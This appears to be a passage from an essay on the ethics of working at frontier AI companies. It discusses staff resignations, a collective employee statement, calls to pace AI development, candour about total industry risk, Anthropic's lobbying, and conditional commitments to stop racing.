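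Anthropic could presumably replace Coxon, but his post had over 115 million views by the next day. He also left two months before any of his stock vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so nobody could plausibly accuse him of exaggerating AI's power to raise the company's value. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger putting the risk above 10 per cent within a decade and admitting that Anthropic has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Hubinger has stayed at the company, although he and Coxon seem to agree that the total risk is far too high.

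A resignation achieves less when its message is vague. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, wrote when he resigned earlier in 2026 that "the world is in peril", but PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* treated his letter mostly as a curiosity. Resignations can also remove an organisation's best critics. The economist Albert Hirschman observed in 1970 that the people who care most about an organisation's failings are often the first to leave.

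Employees can also act together without leaving. In July 2026, staff at the leading companies signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories as of 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Nearly a quarter of the signatories are anonymous. Signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so the list doesn't show what the signatories would give up. But it does weaken the argument from replacement, because Anthropic could fill one vacancy in a few weeks but not 533.

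On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first unilaterally, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Promising to admit evaluators is much easier than promising to pause, but the episode shows that a company can sometimes influence a rival by going first.

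### Duties that remain

Even if abstaining would change very little, a developer or researcher who carries on for that reason can still be candid about the total risk. That means stating the risk from the whole industry, not only the small amount that one company adds, and specifying the time period and the outcome. Hubinger's estimate meets this standard. Coxon complained that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press. Soares gives an example from September, when an interviewer asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei turned to whether Coxon had mainly meant Anthropic.

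People who depend on the companies find it harder to speak candidly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, claims that many safety groups privately agreed with the November statement but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed. He organised the statement, so he has an interest in this explanation, and he didn't name the groups. If he is right, a careful company can add to the total risk by making its critics quieter, and no risk report would record that contribution.

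Fairness requires at least that people who say they can't act alone support limits that would bind everyone, including them. If four of five developers accepted a limit, the fifth would be exploiting their restraint if it kept racing. When no developer is holding back, none is exploiting the others' restraint, so fairness among competitors doesn't oblige any of them to stop first. But a company that prefers this situation to an agreement can't complain that it is trapped.

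Anthropic's lobbying is therefore relevant evidence. The company circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government ask a court to block a dangerous model, but would also override some state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz considers the federal rules too weak to justify overriding state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company would revise the section on state law. He also said that Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into legislation, which is a reasonable explanation for a few months.

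Anyone who takes part only because others would do so anyway has to be ready to stop when the others do. If each of the five developers in the toy case promised to stop once the other four verifiably had, all five could stop together without any of them giving up its position first. The promise requires nothing of a developer until the others stop, so it is easy to make insincerely. A developer can make its promise more credible by admitting inspectors now and stating in advance what evidence it would accept that its rivals have stopped.

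Individuals can apply the same test to themselves. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their effort, he asked to leave Los Alamos. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason but stayed until the bombs were ready.
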